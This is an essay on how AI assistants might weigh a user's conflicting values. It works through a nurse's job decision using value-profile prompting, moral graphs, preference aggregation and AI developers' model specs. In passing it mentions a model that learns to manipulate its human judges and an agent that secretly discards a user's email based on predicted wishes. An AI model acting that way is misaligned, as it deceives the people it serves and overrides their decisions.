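How to resolve a conflict depends partly on what the assistant is doing. If it is predicting whether a user will ring home on Sunday, what she did on past Sundays is a better guide than her intentions. If it is deciding whether to remind her to ring, her intentions should count for more, because a reminder helps only if she wants to make the call. An assistant that relied on her behaviour for both purposes would mostly help her carry on as before.

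### Conflicts that are only mistakes

Some conflicts exist only in the assistant's profile of the user. If the assistant inferred ambition from the nurse's application letters, the apparent conflict between her career and her family may disappear once it sets the letters aside. It may also have mistaken a means for a value. If she wants independence, a job two hours from her mother might suit her as well as one in Toronto.

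Other conflicts are real but come from circumstances. In Schwartz's circle, caring and self-direction belong to neighbouring groups, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to clash. They clash for the nurse because her mother is ill and Toronto is far away, so a later start date or a cheap direct flight could ease the conflict without changing her priorities. An assistant should look for such an option before trying to rank her values.

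Poole and Jahanbakhsh estimated how often people bring value conflicts to a chatbot. They took 10,000 opening requests from WildChat and had a model find the ones that asked for personal advice. It found only 92, of which 23 (25%) involved a conflict. The model counted a conflict whenever two values central to the request came from different broad groups in the circle, so it probably included some compatible pairs. But it missed any conflict that emerged over several messages, as the nurse's did.

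### Selecting the values that bear on the question

The method that Poole and Jahanbakhsh use to steer advice, which multiplies a user's score for each value by its relevance to the question, also decides which values win. Suppose the nurse has filled in the questionnaire herself and now asks whether to accept the March date:

| Value | Her score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | +1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
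| Self-direction in action | +0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Personal security | +0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The method keeps the two values with the highest products, so caring and self-direction guide the reply. The choice is sensitive to the relevance ratings, which a model assigns on a scale of only three steps. If the model rated security as central to a move abroad, with a relevance of 1, security's product would be 0.9. Security would then replace self-direction, and both selected values would favour staying.

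A mistaken profile does more damage. If the assistant had mistaken the user's silence about her mother for indifference and scored caring at -0.2, self-direction and security would guide the reply, and the prompt would list caring as a lower priority. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the list of lower priorities from the prompt, the match between replies and profiles fell from 0.36 to 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. That list therefore makes replies follow the profile more closely, even when the profile is wrong.

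To test the method, the researchers had a model write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict. They paired a held-out set of these dilemmas with the questionnaire answers of 152 people, chosen from a larger survey to be as different as possible. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gave the advice. Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed each value, and they calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's priorities. A third model scored the logic of the advice from 1 to 5.

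| What the model had to work with | Rank correlation | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The selected values and added training | 0.52 | 3.41 |

The added training taught the model, one value at a time, to prefer replies that express that value over replies that don't. This produced the closest match but the weakest reasoning. Human raters saw a smaller drop in logic on a sample of the same replies, from 4.10 with no personalization to 3.88 with selection and training. The automatic judge may therefore have scored some replies lower because of the values they expressed. Selecting two values worked better on both measures than supplying all 19, which suggests that a model has difficulty identifying the relevant parts of a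 long profile.

Readers noticed a much smaller difference than the correlations suggest. When 51 people rated replies for the values they expressed, the selected values scored 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale than they did in replies written without a profile. The raters saw only the version that used selection without training. They also gave an average of 3.2 to values irrelevant to the dilemma, so people seem to find some trace of most values in any advice.

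Selection also leaves the nurse's main conflict unsettled, because caring and self-direction are both in the final two. The model still has to choose between them, since the prompt in every condition demanded a clear recommendation and forbade simply telling the user to balance both options. Replies were hardest to match to users who put power, achievement and similar values first, and easiest for users who put concern for others first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial defaults are the reason. If so, the model might settle the nurse's conflict in her mother's favour because of its training rather than her profile.

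### Asking which value is wiser, and when

A person may put her mother first in a crisis and her own life first in an ordinary week, and a single score for caring can't capture that difference. The moral graph is a method that ties values to contexts. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as the criteria, other than merely instrumental ones, that people use to make choices. By this definition, being able to reach her mother within a day is a value for the nurse because it concerns something she cherishes, while whether a hospital will sponsor a visa is a practical criterion.

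A "values card" lists what a person pays attention to when choosing by a particular value. The cards separate values that share a name. For example, one person who tries to be honest may attend to the strength of the evidence, while another attends to how the listener might misunderstand. Similarly, one nurse might see caring as spending hours at her mother's bedside, while another might see it as making sure her mother knows she would come.

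The method builds the graph in four steps:

1. GPT-4 interviews each participant about a difficult request to a chatbot and writes a values card. If the participant answers with a slogan, GPT-4 asks about choices they have made in their own life and what they paid attention to.
2. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's in a particular context.
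3. Participants judge whether the person in the story became wiser. A value is wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other in that context. It may clarify what was important about the other value, or balance that value against further concerns.
4. If a majority agrees, the program draws an arrow from one value to the other. PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, then finds the leading values. A value ranks higher if people judged it wiser than values that had themselves ranked well.

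Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, who discussed a Christian girl considering an abortion, a child who refuses to do his homework, or the weapons used by rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. This produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw where their own value was placed, 89% thought its position was fair. Those who began with ideological slogans felt as well represented as the other participants.

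The graph reduces conflict in several ways. The interview replaces slogans with the concerns behind them, and each arrow applies only in a stated context, so two values that seemed opposed may apply in different situations. Where a real conflict remains, participants may agree on a third value that balances the two. The researchers left the remaining conflicts, about 4% of the total, unresolved.

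The graph was designed to combine many people's values into a target for training a model, but an assistant could use the same structure for one person. The nurse might say that running her own life comes first in an ordinary week, but being with her mother comes first when her mother gets worse. A value that balances the two might be "live where I like, as long as I can get home within a day". This would be more useful to her agent than a pair of scores, because the agent could use it to accept a job in Toronto that offers emergency leave and rule out one that doesn't.

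The method's weak point is that it asks whether a person in a story became "wiser" by changing values, because people may vote for the value that sounds more respectable. Few would say that a daughter became wiser by spending less time with her sick mother, although some daughters do need to learn that. The stories make the problem worse because Klingefjord and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants, and they could measure this effect by having the model write a story for each change and another for its reverse. If people approved of both the change from independence to duty and the change back, their votes would be weak evidence about either value.

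It is also unclear how much the contexts matter. Participants endorsed values from other people's scenarios about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise to new situations. But many of the values might equally be too broad to depend on the situation, which would weaken the reason for tying them to contexts. The researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so they could not test how one would behave. One reader commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a forum post about the study, warned that a model trained hard to produce text that scores well on such values might learn to manipulate the people who judge it.

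### Adding up partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a research agenda for combining a person's contradictory preferences into one ranking. It starts with partial preferences, which compare two imagined situations that differ in one respect. For example, a person might prefer sleeping after a night shift to lying awake. Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how intensely the person holds it. To find these preferences without creating new ones, Armstrong would ask short hypothetical questions that don't draw the person into long reasoning.

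In Armstrong's scheme, second-order preferences, which he calls meta-preferences, raise or lower the weights of ordinary ones. A simplified version of the calculation is

$$U(x) = \sum_i m_i\, w_i\, p_i(x)$$

where $p_i(x)$ is how well option $x$ satisfies preference $i$, from -1 to 1, $w_i$ is the weight of that preference, and $m_i$ is the adjustment from meta-preferences, which is 1 if there is none. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple imaginary agent whose preferences contradict one another. For the nurse, it might look like this:

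| Partial preference | Weight | March start | June start | Refusing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting out of the flat | 3 | +1 | +0.5 | -1 |
| Being near her mother | 2 | -1 | 0 | +1 |
| Advancing her career | 1 | +1 | +1 | -1 |
| Total | | 2 | 2.5 | -2 |

The June start ranks first, although it isn't the best option for either of her two strongest preferences. Armstrong expects adding preferences together to produce such compromises naturally, because a person's preferences are seldom completely opposed.

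Now suppose she writes, "I shouldn't let some dirty dishes decide this." The assistant treats this as a meta-preference, halves the weight on getting out of the flat and raises the weight on her mother from 2 to 3. The totals become -0.5 for March, 1.75 for June and 0.5 for refusing. June is still the best option. But if the hospital won't wait until June, the meta-preference changes the advice from accepting the job to refusing it.

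Much therefore depends on what she meant by that remark. She may have been embarrassed to give a reason that sounded trivial for a big decision, but months of broken sleep are bad for her and possibly for her patients. If so, an assistant that treated the remark as a correction of her other preferences would discount a serious problem because she had described it modestly.

In Armstrong's scheme, a strong love or aversion can outweigh a meta-preference, such as a vague wish to be more dutiful. But someone has to decide how strong each preference is and how to put them on a common scale, and the nurse's messages contain little evidence about either. Different reasonable choices would give different totals, and there is no separate record of her true preferences to check them against. Armstrong hopes that most reasonable versions of the method would at least avoid disastrous results, which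 is a more plausible standard than finding the one right answer.

The scheme does handle mistaken beliefs well. If the nurse wants Toronto only because she wrongly thinks it pays better, the assistant should count her preference for better pay, not her preference for Toronto.

### Which wishes does she stand behind?

The idea that some preferences have authority over others owes much to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. His "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes an addict who craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him to act. This second-order preference conflicts with his first-order one, so when he takes the drug he is in a sense acting against his own will. Another addict might be perfectly happy with his craving. A helpful assistant would treat the two very differently, even though they behave the same way.

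Frankfurt's distinction applies most clearly when a present wish conflicts with a considered one. At the end of a terrible shift, the nurse asks her agent to send a furious resignation. A week earlier, she had asked it to stop her from sending emails when she was angry. If the agent delays the email and asks her to confirm it in the morning, it follows the preference she expressed for this kind of moment, and she can still resign.

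It is much less clear what the agent should do once it has inferred the second-order preference. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order preference is still only a preference, and that its being second-order doesn't explain why it should override the others. Frankfurt later put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a wish. That helps with the addict, but the nurse is torn and may not yet identify wholeheartedly with either her wish to leave or her wish to stay.

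A person's considered preference can also be worse than the impulse they disapprove of. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he gets the chance, he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck responds to good moral reasons that his explicit beliefs leave out. An assistant that helped Huck act on his considered judgment would have helped return Jim to slavery.

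The nurse's case is far less dramatic, but she may have absorbed a similar rule. If her relatives have always told her that a good daughter stays close, "I ought to want to be near Mum" could be a standard she now accepts or just a criticism she has learned to repeat. An assistant could look at whether she says it when nobody has brought up her family, or whether she feels relief or resentment at the thought of staying. It should also check that she said it before the assistant did. All of this is weak evidence, and resentment is especially inconclusive because people can resent duties they sincerely accept.

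### Values without a common scale

Adding up weighted preferences assumes that some amount of independence is worth exactly as much to the nurse as a month with her mother. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them, and that a person can be rational without being able to rank every pair of options.

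Philosophers such as Ruth Chang use a test to distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. Suppose the nurse can't say whether she would rather take the March job or refuse it. If the two options were equally good to her, a slightly higher salary would make taking the job better than refusing it. But she would probably be just as torn if the hospital offered another $500 a year. She prefers the job with the raise to the job without it, yet neither version is clearly better or worse than refusing.

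An assistant can represent this by using a range of weights $W$ instead of a single set. It treats option $x$ as better than option $y$ only if every set of weights in the range agrees:

$$U_w(x) > U_w(y) \quad \text{for all } w \in W$$

Suppose the weight on getting out of the flat could be anything from 1.5 to 3, and the weight on being near her mother anything from 2 to 3. With the other numbers in the table unchanged, the June start beats both other options under every combination, so the agent can recommend asking for June without knowing how she ranks her values. If the hospital says no, the agent has no basis for choosing between starting in March and refusing, because March wins by 4 points at one extreme and loses by 1 at the other.

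The nurse will have to choose eventually, but her choice may be a commitment rather than evidence of an existing exchange rate between her values. Chang argues that when the reasons for two options don't settle the matter, a person can commit to one of them and so help to decide what kind of life she will have. If the nurse moves to Toronto as a commitment of this kind, her decision doesn't reveal a ranking that an assistant could have calculated in advance. An agent that accepted the job for her based on such a calculation would have taken that decision from her, even if she was content with the result.

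However, an assistant that treated values as incommensurable in every conflict could not decide whether to book the nurse a cheaper flight that leaves earlier, even though she would be happy for it to choose. A wide range of weights makes sense for choices that could change the course of her life, but a single rough estimate is enough for most others.

### What developers tell their models

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of trying to maximise anyone's preferences. AI companies already write such standards. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment where instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model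 Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the revised document, alongside minimizing harm, honesty, human agency and care. Under the Spec, an instruction is ordinarily the clearest signal of what a person values.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec never allows a preference inferred from context to override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level of authority. A model should also keep what a user said separate from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

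So if the nurse tells her agent to accept the March date, the agent can't decline on the grounds that her profile ranks caring first. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for putting instructions first. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The same reasoning seems to apply to an agent that claims to know what one user really wants.

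A model that followed every instruction literally would also serve people badly, and the Spec is meant to allow for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage under which the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, for example before sending an angry email they might later regret. The model may raise such considerations, but it must not treat a prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. This rule would prevent the nurse's agent from secretly discarding her resignation letter, even if it predicted with high confidence that she would later be grateful.

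Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that several principles already support, so they teach little about hard cases. The nurse's case is a hard one. It seems helpful for the agent to mention her mother once before accepting the job, but three times would be nagging, and the passages on inferred wishes don't set a limit. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

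The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the model a longer list of things to consider. These include the user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind them, unstated standards a reply should meet, the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and the user's wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing. Anthropic also warns Claude against paternalism and against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's document relies more on rules of action and Anthropic's more on character.

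The two documents would usually lead to much the same reply to the nurse. If she asks for help wording her acceptance letter, either would allow an assistant to mention that she could ask for a later start and then write the letter she wants. But OpenAI's rule risks letting an assistant stay silent about something important because she never asked about it. Anthropic's emphasis on flourishing gives the assistant a reason to speak up, but it also relies on the model's idea of a flourishing life, which may again favor what is respectable. A model that associates flourishing with close families could keep steering her toward home in the name of her wellbeing.

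Rules from outside the profile matter most when the nurse's wishes conflict with other people's interests. Her profile counts her flatmate's interests only as far as she cares about him, and at present she cares little. Even a perfect synthesis of her values might therefore recommend leaving him with the rent. Klingefjord and colleagues point out more generally that a model can carry out its user's intentions faithfully and still harm everyone else. The assistant could help her give proper notice, find a replacement tenant or negotiate a date, but it shouldn't help her deceive him about the lease.

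The nurse's own interests can also require the assistant to withhold what it knows. KIberblick describes an example in the Spec in which a user has told the model she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. The nurse's agent would likewise have to ask the Toronto hospital for a later date without mentioning that her mother is ill, unless she chose to give that reason.

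### Laying the conflict before her

An assistant that has found a real conflict can describe it to the nurse and let her settle it. It might write: "I can accept March today. They may also agree to June, which would mean three more months in the flat but more time before you're far from home. Shall I ask about June first?" This is safer than telling her that she values both independence and caring, because she would probably agree whatever her priorities were, and it would not help her decide.

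The message is also useful if the profile is wrong, because she can say in a few words that she doesn't want more time near home. If the assistant had instead set caring at -0.2 and selected values on that basis, it would have confidently recommended March, and she would not have known that it had left anything out.

The wording doesn't mention the nurse's mother. The nurse dropped that subject as soon as it came up, and she may not want an assistant to return to it while she is dealing with a job offer. "Far from home" lets her bring up her mother or ignore the hint. If her answer suggests she hasn't thought about what would happen if her mother got worse, the assistant might need to be more direct, because she could regret deciding without considering it.

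A description of a conflict can steer her, just as a leading question can. The assistant could describe the downsides of each date equally plainly, without suggesting what a good daughter or an ambitious nurse would do. Because the decision is so large, it could also give her a day to think if the hospital's deadline allows.

She may answer, "I don't know, just tell me what you'd do." The assistant then has a good reason to take a side because she has asked it to. It could recommend asking for June, explain that she would keep the job but sleep badly for three more months, and add that it would change its advice if the flat were making her ill. She can then see the assumptions behind the advice and correct any that are wrong.

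If the hospital refuses and she accepts March, the assistant should store "Accepted March after asking for June." This is accurate and leaves open what she would do if her mother got worse. "Values independence above family" would be a poor summary of a choice she made between two dates under a deadline.
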